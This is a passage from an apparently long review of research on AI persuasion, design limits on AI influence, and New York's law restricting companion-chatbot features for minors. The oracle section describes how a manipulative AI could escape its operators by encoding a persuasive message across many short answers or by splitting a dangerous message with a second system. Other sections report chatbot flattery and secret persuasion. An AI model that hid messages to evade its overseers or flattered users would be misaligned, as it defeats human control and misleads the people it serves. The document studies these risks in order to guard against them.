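| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The most persuasive conversations averaged about seven times as many false claims (6.6 versus 0.9), but also more than three times as many true ones (15.5 versus 4.7).

False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made open models about 5 points more accurate without a clear change in persuasiveness. Developers can therefore work on accuracy separately, though the resulting model may be just as persuasive with true statements.

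This makes it hard to remove persuasiveness from a useful reasoner. If the bridge checker lists the force on a joint, the strength of the plate and the clause of the code that applies, the engineer has good reason to order a repair and is more likely to do so. Giving her fewer facts would reduce the system's influence on her, but she would also have less to check.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

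AI also appears to out-persuade people because it supplies facts quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for the same ten UK policies by text, and the listeners weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

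| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

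The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

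The limit on length and speed reduced the AI's influence without changing its weights, but the limited version was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

In a separate test, the listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, both compared with a conversation about something else.

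*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) casts some doubt on the role of facts in persuasion. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people, on the issues of the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. The models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but telling them to use information did not make them more persuasive overall. This instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

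The three researchers then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten techniques. Prominent use of sources and numbers had no clear link with changes of opinion. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest link. But a model may be more likely to suggest a petition once the user has started to agree, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. The two research teams also measured different things, because a model can make dozens of factual claims without naming a source or giving a number.

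People changed their opinions less in conversations where the model expressed uncertainty or described trade-offs. If expressing uncertainty does make a model less persuasive, a developer could reduce its influence and improve its reasoning at the same time by having it do so. For example, a bridge checker would be less convincing if it reported that its traffic figures were ten years old, but the engineer would make a better decision.

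### Whether reasoning makes a model more persuasive

A good reasoner might persuade by working out what each listener knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game. The persuader knows how three proposals would affect three outcomes, such as the speed of AI development and public trust. The target knows only five of these nine effects and prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want. Revealing the other four would make the target choose another unwanted proposal, so the persuader has to reveal only the right ones.

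OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders each tried to persuade a program that responded only to facts. When they could see the program's values and knowledge, o3 succeeded 65 percent of the time and people succeeded 22 percent of the time. When they had to find these out by asking, o3 succeeded only 6 percent of the time, no better than revealing facts at random, while people succeeded 29 percent of the time. The model asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

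The result changed when people, rather than a program, played the target. Even without seeing what the target knew and valued, o3 succeeded in 51 percent of games, against 34 percent for human persuaders. It also did better than human persuaders when the targets kept their own opinions. Its lead was statistically clear only when it could see information about the target, and some conditions had only about 40 games. Still, o3 was at least as persuasive as people, even though it was bad at finding out what a listener was thinking. People volunteer information that the program kept back, and they respond to things other than facts.

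Newer models may be better at this kind of planning. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to give simulated characters particular beliefs without talking to them, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For instance, a model could make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard by letting her see it there and moving it after she leaves. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Every model, like the human participants, succeeded more often at producing true beliefs than false ones.

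*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured what reasoning adds to persuasion by switching it on and off in the same models as they tried to change each other's answers. When the persuader reasoned in private, its success rate on factual questions changed by −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7 points in three models. When the persuader also showed its reasoning to the other model, success rose by 21 points on average.

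In one comparison, the success rate was 46.3 percent without the reasoning and 65.8 percent with it. Much of that gain had little to do with logic, since replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length gave 62.3 percent, and repeating the conclusion gave 70.9 percent. Reasoning was more useful for resisting persuasion, because models that reasoned before answering were less likely to give up a correct answer.

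People probably wouldn't find filler convincing, and the published research appears to lack this kind of on-off comparison with human listeners. Reasoning also has mixed effects on how well a model understands people. *PerSo* (2026) reports that reasoning helped two of the larger Qwen 3.5 models recognise a listener's emotions, raising one model's score from 41.0 to 48.75 percent, but made the models slightly worse at recognising what the listener intended to do. On this evidence, a developer could keep a model's reasoning without making it much more persuasive, as long as the reasoning didn't also lead to longer answers with more facts.

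### Lasting effects and everyday use

Most of a conversation's effect fades. In the Levers experiments, people who had talked with GPT-4o kept 36 to 42 percent of the change after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned their listeners again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot still influenced moral judgements after two weeks, but the experiment had only about 50 participants.

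Researchers had also paid people to have these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose assistant and let them get used to it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some had a version with secret instructions to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

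The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument, given to another group at the end, moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the question, the secret persuasion would have changed about 1 percent of votes, though possibly none, and the open argument about 21 percent.

The assistant had few chances to persuade. After five weeks it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to influence. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, but by the end 40 percent still hadn't seen a mention. How much a persuasive model influences people depends heavily on how often the subject comes up. The company running the service can affect this without changing the model. The experiment covered one political issue, and an assistant that recommends products or gives personal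 advice would have many more chances to persuade.

### Would removing psychology texts help?

Skladany proposes keeping research on human weaknesses out of training data, which assumes that models get much of their persuasive power from that research. None of the experiments described here removed psychology texts from a model's training data, so they test this assumption only indirectly.

Most of the indirect evidence counts against the idea that filtering out psychology would make models less persuasive, at least for political argument. Models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts about the issue, and the filter would leave facts about taxes or immigration in place. Instructions to use moral reframing or deep canvassing made them less persuasive, and personal details helped only slightly. o3 was persuasive with human targets even though it had trouble finding out what a target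 knew.

But a model that does badly when told to use a psychological technique may still use others without being told. Every model in these experiments, including those given the simplest instructions, was probably trained on a good deal of writing about psychology. That training might have shaped which facts the models included and how they worded them, and the experiments can't separate its influence from the effect of the facts themselves.

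Skladany's list also consists mainly of findings about how people make choices, such as anchoring and present bias. These may matter much more when an assistant presents three insurance policies and a higher former price than in a debate about immigration. Filtering them out could therefore make a sales assistant less manipulative even if it didn't make a model less persuasive about politics, provided that the model didn't learn the same tricks from advertisements.

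A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would train two models on the same amount of text, one of them without the psychology, and assign people at random to talk with one or the other. Suppose that people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for their starting views. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between the models, the researchers would need about

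2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ *d*² ≈ 6,300 ÷ *d*²

people for each model. That is about 6,300 each for a difference of one point and 700 each for three points, far fewer in total than took part in the Levers experiments. The models wouldn't have to be large either, since Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly bigger than the models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments, moved opinions by about 6 points. It had learned from far more text than those models, however, so the researchers would first have to check that their unfiltered model could persuade anyone. They would also need to test shopping or personal advice as well as politics, because those are the uses in which the banned findings are most likely to matter.

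## Designing systems that have less influence on their users

A developer can limit a model's influence without knowing what makes it persuasive, by restricting what it says, how it says it and to whom. The strictest limits allow only a few fixed answers. Milder ones let the system talk freely but restrict the relationship it builds with users, how authoritative it seems, or how many people it can reach.

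### Choosing from a short list

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe two designs for a question-answering system that would manipulate its users if it could. As a worst case, they assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, earns the highest possible reward by escaping, and can write at least one message that would get somebody to release it.

Their low-bandwidth oracle can't send that message, because it has to choose its answer from a list. Suppose an investor wants to know which of eight shares will do best next week. The operators list the eight names, having satisfied themselves that none of them could lead to an escape. The system picks one and the investor acts on it. After a week, the operators rank the shares by performance and give the system a reward of

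R = (*n* − *r*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of shares and *r* is the rank of the one it picked. The best share earns 1, the third best earns 5/7 and the worst earns nothing. The episode then ends, and nothing that happens later affects the reward.

A choice among eight options carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is too little for an argument or a threat. But 1,000 such answers can carry up to 3,000 bits, or 375 characters at eight bits each, which is enough for a short persuasive letter. A system that also had to answer well could hide less. If two of the eight options were always tied for best, it could hide one bit in each answer, or 125 characters in 1,000 answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore make the reward for each answer independent of later events, so that the system gains nothing from spreading a message over many answers.

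Operators can also combine answers from two systems. Suppose they trust messages of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one system for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But if they can't check the first half until they have both, each system can supply half of a dangerous message, and both systems gain when somebody reads it. Splitting the answer is safe only if the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

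Even a very short answer can become true because the system gave it. If the system names a share that will rise, for example, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the system gives it. The system's answer doesn't affect whether a steel plate is too thin, but it can often affect next week's share prices.

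When a system can only choose its answer from a short list, the user mainly loses the explanation. A bridge checker that may only name one of 1,024 joints can reason as well as before, but the engineer has to work out what is wrong with the joint herself. The same limit would make a tutor or a system that drafts contracts useless, because its purpose is to produce the explanation or the text.

### Answering as if nobody will read it

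The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it has no reason to manipulate the reader. For a small, random share of questions, an "erasure" occurs and nobody ever sees the answer. Software records the answer, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the system for accuracy. In all other cases, the operators shut the system down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

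R = I × S(F, *o*)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the operators asked about, and *o* is the system's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − *o*)², under which an honest estimate has the highest expected score. The system earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is its estimate of F in a world where nobody reads it. It also mustn't be able to predict the erasures, because it would then have no reason to answer well when people were going to read the answer.

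Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When they published a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, publishing a prediction of 6 gives

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

An ordinary system rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could predict 10.5, and publishing that prediction would make it true (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5). The counterfactual system learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero for the predictions nobody saw, but not for the published ones.

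*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope for predictions that prove false because someone acts on them. If asked whether a bridge will fail, a counterfactual oracle would describe the danger that exists if nobody reads its answer, and an engineer who reads it could then remove that danger.

The design has practical drawbacks. If 1 percent of answers are erased, 1,000 questions yield only ten rewards to learn from. Somebody also has to find out the true answer in those cases. If the question is whether a treatment works, for example, doctors would have to test it without having seen the prediction. They also couldn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes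 a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's internal model of the world, so no real answer has to be erased.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about incentives with a diagram of what affects what. The actual state of the world no longer affects the reward, so the system no longer has an incentive to influence it. This reasoning applies to a system that does whatever earns the most reward. But a language model may have picked up manipulative habits from its training text, and later removing the reward for manipulation wouldn't necessarily remove those habits.

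### Answers that people can check

A system's persuasiveness matters much less if users can check its answers without trusting it. The clearest example is a computer-checked proof. The system writes its proof in a formal language, and a fairly simple program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so eloquence can't help an invalid proof pass.

The program doesn't check whether the theorem means what the reader thinks it means. If the system also wrote the formal definition of a "safe" bridge, that definition could cover only bicycle traffic, and the program would still accept the proof. The system could also hide a message in a long proof, for instance in the names of its variables. An operator could prevent this by having people write the theorem themselves and showing them only that theorem and the program's one-bit verdict. Mathematicians would then know that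 the theorem was true but learn none of the ideas behind the proof.

Most questions have a weaker check or none.

| Question | Possible check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Does this theorem follow from these axioms? | A proof-checking program | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Is this joint too weak? | Redoing one calculation | Whether the load figures are right |
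| Is the whole bridge free of flaws? | Reviewing every joint | Kinds of failure that nobody thought of |
| Which share will do best this week? | Waiting a week | Whether the answer moved the price |
| Which research project deserves funding? | Funding it and a randomly chosen one, then comparing them | The projects that nobody funded |
| Was I wrong to shout at my brother? | None | The whole answer |

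Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves suggested the comparison of research projects. Each comparison costs an extra grant, and a single one may only reflect luck.

Some of the most common questions are about the user's own conduct, and the answers are among the hardest to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that flattery about a person's behaviour is hard to verify against any outside standard. A model can even flatter users by contradicting them, as when it tells someone who admits to a mistake that they did what was right for them. Because these answers are so hard to check, developers have to limit the model's influence itself.

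### Simulated emotion and attachment

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, propose many limits on the relationship between an assistant and its user. A developer could avoid phrases such as "I feel", give the assistant a voice that doesn't sound human, and remind users that they aren't talking to a person. The assistant shouldn't tell a returning user that it missed them. Therapists, who are friendly but keep some emotional distance, could serve as a model. Later trials have tested several of these proposals, and some laws now restrict the same features.

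In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used steering to make five versions of the model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in becoming friends. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one, on scales from 0 to 100.

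| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling that the model understood them | +10.3 |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, indistinguishable from zero |

A developer could therefore remove these friendly features without making the assistant seem less useful. Users would enjoy it less at first, but the gap in how engaging they found the models shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The warmer models slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing after a month. The trial varied all the friendly features together, so it can't show how much of the attachment came from simulated emotion alone.

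Making a model only somewhat less warm could increase users' attachment to it. Attachment peaked about halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest version, so a developer who toned down the warmest version by half would have made people more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the peak.

Taking a relationship with an AI away can also hurt users. Gabriel and colleagues discuss Replika, a companion app whose owner withdrew some features in early 2023, although users had come to depend on their companions as friends. They argue that developers have a duty of care once users depend on an assistant, which suggests setting limits on these relationships before people become attached.

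### Memory and shorter sessions

Gabriel and colleagues also suggest limiting what an assistant remembers, because memory makes it seem familiar and trustworthy. They add that this may make it less useful. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) recommends that regulators cap memory between sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, because memory speeds up attachment.

The trials give only limited support for such a cap. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without it. But memory had little or no effect on most measures of attachment, although it made the model seem slightly more like a friend. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026)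 reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that forgot everything after each conversation. Months or years of stored memories might have a larger effect than these trials could detect.

Memory may matter more because it encourages flattery. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students and asked models for personal advice with and without this background. A summary of the user, like those that memory features store, increased overly agreeable answers by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. *OP-Bench* (2026) also found that memory made replies more deferential, and that more sophisticated memory systems tended to over-personalise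 more. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests that developers may be able to train away the flattery instead of removing memory, which would keep the assistant more useful.

Shorter sessions seem unlikely to do much to prevent attachment or dependence. Gabriel and colleagues suggest reminders to take a break, and time limits that parents could set for children. But Kirk and colleagues' participants became attached in sessions of at most ten minutes. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot and how their use changes over time indicate dependence better than session length does. Limiting the number of sessions a day might therefore do more than limiting their length, though it would also restrict students who return several times a day for help with algebra.

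A time limit for everyone would also inconvenience many people to protect a few. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15 percent of its weekly users. On a service with 100 million weekly users, that would be 150,000 people. The limit would also apply to the other 99.85 million, who might only be using the service for work.

### Flattery

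The evidence for limiting flattery is much stronger. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering model. After one conversation, those who talked with the flattering model were about one point more convinced on a seven-point scale that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

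In separate experiments with written replies, neither using a neutral, machine-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect. A developer who removes the emojis and adds an AI label but leaves the agreement in place would probably achieve little.

In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than a neutral one did (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. In another of their experiments, people rated the flattering and neutral versions about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. A developer who removes flattery mostly gives up popularity. When 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because it was easy to talk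 to and seemed to understand them best.

Making a model less warm, which limits its influence on users, may also improve its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to write in a warmer style. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Scores on school mathematics barely changed, so the warm models could apparently still reason but were less likely to give an unwelcome answer. Error rates for three models trained to be cold ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

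### Limits on authority

People may also accept an answer because the system seems to know everything. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an assistant should mark which statements come from a web search, let users highlight a claim to see sources for it, use less authoritative language, and occasionally remind users of what it doesn't know.

Sources help only if people read them. In the most persuasive political conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied, the models made about 22 checkable claims. A user who spent two minutes reading the source for each claim would need about 44 minutes per conversation. A list of links could also make a weak argument look well supported. Sources are more useful when the answer depends on only a few of them, such as when a tool that checks bridge designs cites the clause of the design code that a joint violates.

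Expressions of uncertainty have to vary with the evidence. If a system adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, the phrase carries no information, and users will soon stop reading it. If the bridge checker gives some joints a 90 percent chance of being faulty and others 20 percent, and these figures prove accurate over many joints, the engineer can decide which to inspect first. She knows more and is less likely to defer to the system blindly. Developers have to test and train for accurate probabilities, which is harder than adding a disclaimer.

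Presenting opposing arguments lets the user see what a one-sided answer leaves out. The neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial presented several perspectives without taking sides. This suits a quarrel or a career decision, but not every question has good arguments on both sides. If a calculation shows that a plate is too thin, giving equal space to the argument that it might hold would mislead an engineer.

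An appearance of balance can be risky. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, among participants who read flattering replies, those who thought the adviser was more objective were swayed more. A system that displays sources and talks about fairness but still tells users what they want to hear could therefore influence them more than one that openly takes their side.

### Limits on reach

A limit on reach restricts how many conversations a system can have, or who it can have them with, without changing the conversations themselves. An operator could let a system reply only to the person who asked, contact only people on an approved list, or send no more than 20 messages a day. These rules make it harder for a propagandist to run thousands of conversations at once, and harder for a system with its own goals to recruit outsiders. Gabriel and colleagues also suggest age checks and a default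 "safe mode" that keeps an assistant off certain high-risk topics.

The number of people who use an assistant can matter more than how strongly it influences each of them. If secret persuasion changed 1 percent of users' votes, which is roughly Velez and colleagues' estimate, an assistant used by 1,000 voters would change ten votes, and one used by ten million would change 100,000.

These limits don't affect reasoning, but they prevent some useful work. An assistant that can't write to strangers can't ask five suppliers for a price, and a bridge checker that can't contact the road authority has to wait until the engineer is awake. A cap on the number of users would also leave some people without the system. Gabriel and colleagues warn that if only some people have capable assistants, those people may gain undue influence over everyone else.

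Users can get around limits on a system's reach by copying its text into their own messages or by opening several accounts. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model without the limits. There seems to be little experimental evidence on how well these limits work, in contrast to limits on warmth or flattery.

### When persuasion is useful

The main objection to all these limits is that a system barred from persuading people may also fail to correct a false belief or give a warning that people heed. Some systems help people by changing their beliefs. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that challenges people's beliefs about a breakup. A week after one session, users were less distressed than a comparison group that had only filled in questionnaires. Some users found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable and others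 valued it. A rule against changing anyone's beliefs would forbid this chatbot but might allow the flattering models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because they mostly agreed with people.

One reply is that agreement is also a form of influence, since it made people more sure of themselves. On this view, the rule should restrict how a system may change minds but leave it free to contradict people. Limits on flattery and warmth make corrections more likely, as suggested by the finding that the cold models contradicted false beliefs more readily than the warm ones. Even the strictest designs allow warnings, since a list of permitted answers can include "unsafe" and a counterfactual oracle has a strong incentive to report a danger.

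This reply doesn't fully answer the worry about warnings, because people may ignore a plain warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bridge-checking system issues 1,000 warnings. If the warnings are plain reports, engineers check the calculations, then repair 80 percent of the faulty joints and 10 percent of the sound ones. If the warnings are forceful appeals, engineers repair 95 percent of both the faulty and the sound joints without checking.

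| Warnings that are correct | Extra faulty joints repaired after a forceful appeal | Extra sound joints repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 135 | 85 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 75 | 425 |

If a missed fault could kill people, the forceful appeal might be justified even in the second row. But the benefit depends on how often the system is right, and engineers who no longer check its warnings have no way to notice when the system gets worse.

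Changing what happens after a warning may be a better way to make people heed it. The operator could require a second engineer to review every warning that the first one dismisses, or keep the bridge closed until somebody redoes the calculation. Similarly, Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an assistant put a user who mentions suicide in touch with a prevention hotline, where a trained person can do the persuading. These arrangements take time and staff, and they work best for dangers that somebody foresaw.

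A user might ignore doctors and relatives but take medicine if a trusted companion chatbot urged it. A developer who limits attachment to the chatbot gives up that chance to help, but the same attachment would make the user just as likely to follow the chatbot's advice when it was wrong.

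## Laws and company rules on AI influence

Some of the limits that researchers have tested on warmth, flattery and memory are becoming law. The new rules restrict systems that influence people's feelings or form relationships with them, and mostly leave alone systems that help with tasks. Many products do both. A teenager may ask the same assistant for help with algebra and for comfort after a quarrel, so legislators have to decide whether to restrict the whole product or only some features.

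### The twelve features in New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), on October 28, 2026. The law bars operators, meaning anyone who provides a chatbot to users in the state, from offering any of twelve features to users they know are under 18 or whose age they haven't checked.

| Restricted feature | Invented example |
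|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or feels human emotions | "I missed you" |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "As your teacher, I expect better" |
| Presenting personal opinions or emotional appeals, even on request | "I think you should forgive her" |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "What a brilliant question" |
| Raising the user's emotions without being asked | "You seem sad today" |
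| Using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Mentioning yesterday's quarrel |
| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | "It hurts when you log off" |
| Other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Depends on the regulations |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Tips for skipping meals |
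| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | "Let's keep this between us" |
| Pursuing engagement at the expense of safety guardrails | Prolonging a chat that should end with a hotline number |
| Sexually explicit material | An explicit story |

The clauses on emotion, opinion, flattery and memory go much further than stopping chatbots from promoting self-harm to children, which few people would oppose. They restrict how a system relates to its user even when what it tells the user is harmless. The sponsor's reason, according to Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, is that some chatbots simulate sadness when a young user leaves, so that guilt keeps the user talking. Many teenagers could be affected. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, cited by Popular AI (2026) in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, 72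 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month.

Some clauses have better evidence behind them than others. Flattery made people surer of themselves and less willing to repair a relationship in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

The memory clause is also the only one of the twelve that limits input. It restricts the use of stored information, so an operator may keep yesterday's conversation as long as the system doesn't draw on it. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. In that case, the law may bar the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child. The chatbot could still tell every user that the bar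 contains peanuts. The clause covers only information "acquired from the user", so an allergy that a parent entered in the account settings also seems to fall outside it. Both solutions depend on somebody foreseeing the danger, so neither helps with a detail that only the child thought to mention.

### Penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can ask a court to stop a violation, order compensation for users, take the operator's profits and impose a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The court can also order the operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the original bill would have let injured users sue for punitive damages. It also mentions a news report that the law will take effect on June 1, 2027, but the bill text gives January 1.

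The law doesn't specify how to count violations. A tutoring service that flattered 40 children ten times each would face a maximum penalty of $25,000 if the flattery feature counted as one violation, $1 million if each child counted as one, and $10 million if each remark did.

The law also doesn't make clear whether a single bad sentence violates it. It covers design features that produce the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction, and no operator can guarantee that a language model will never produce one. If a system sends minors ten million replies a day and flatters them in one out of every 100,000, they will receive 100 flattering replies a day. An operator could argue that a stray remark isn't a "design feature", but a court would have to decide.

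### Whether a general assistant can be exempt

S9051B defines a covered system as generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This describes nearly every chatbot, including one that checks bridge designs, so it is mainly the exemptions that separate task systems from companions.

There are exemptions for customer service and for a business's internal use. The most important exemption for a reasoning system covers a chatbot that an operator provides solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A school engineering club could probably use the bridge checker under this exemption if the checker answered only questions about loads and steel.

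A general assistant almost certainly can't qualify, because it answers questions about films and friendships as well as helping with research. A court would be unlikely to let an operator define the purpose as "research on any subject", since the condition would then exclude nothing. A homework helper is a harder case. It might limit itself to the school curriculum, but that includes novels about love and lessons on mental health.

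The word "unable" also sets a strict standard. Developers usually keep a language model on one subject by instructing it, but instructions to withhold something can fail when the format of the prompt changes, as they did in Zhang's experiments. A separate program that blocks requests on other topics would be more reliable, but if it stopped 99.9 percent of a million such requests, the assistant would still answer 1,000. Data filtering could make a model worse at discussing other topics, but the model would still reply. The law doesn't specify how many off-topic requests an assistant can answer and still count as unable to respond to them.

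A general assistant doesn't need the exemption if it has none of the twelve features. Its operator can remove them for everyone in New York, or only for users who haven't passed an age check. Removing them should leave most of the system's reasoning intact. A maths tutor can find the error in 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 without claiming to be proud of the pupil. The memory clause may impair the tutor more, depending on what counts as a matter "personal to the user". If a pupil's habit of adding denominators is a personal matter, the tutor has to identify it again in every session.

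The law also fails to cover influence within technical conversations, because the legislature defined the exemption by topic. The exemption lifts the whole ban, so an exempt research assistant could flatter a child about her bridge design without breaking this law. That can do more harm than flattering her about a drawing, because she may stop looking for weak joints in the bridge.

### Vague terms and free speech

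Industry groups objected to the bill's wording before it passed. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered products that don't cause the harms legislators had in mind, including homework tools, coding assistants and accessibility applications. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued in a letter of June 4 (CCIA, 2026) that companies couldn't tell in advance whether they were complying. It warned that the ban on encouraging self-isolation might stop a chatbot from giving basic public health advice, such as telling people with an infectious disease to stay home. It also predicted that minors would move to foreign or underground companion services.

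The draft that CCIA criticised prohibited putting flattery ahead of the user's safety, but the enacted text prohibits flattery without mentioning safety. This makes the clause much broader, although nobody has to weigh a compliment against a risk to apply it. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," which could be flattery, an emotional appeal or the kind of encouragement that gets a frightened child to talk to an adult. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Forum, told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

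The free-speech objection is also based on vagueness. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the unclear language raises concerns under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. A company that can't tell which sentences are unlawful will probably withhold many lawful ones from its users.

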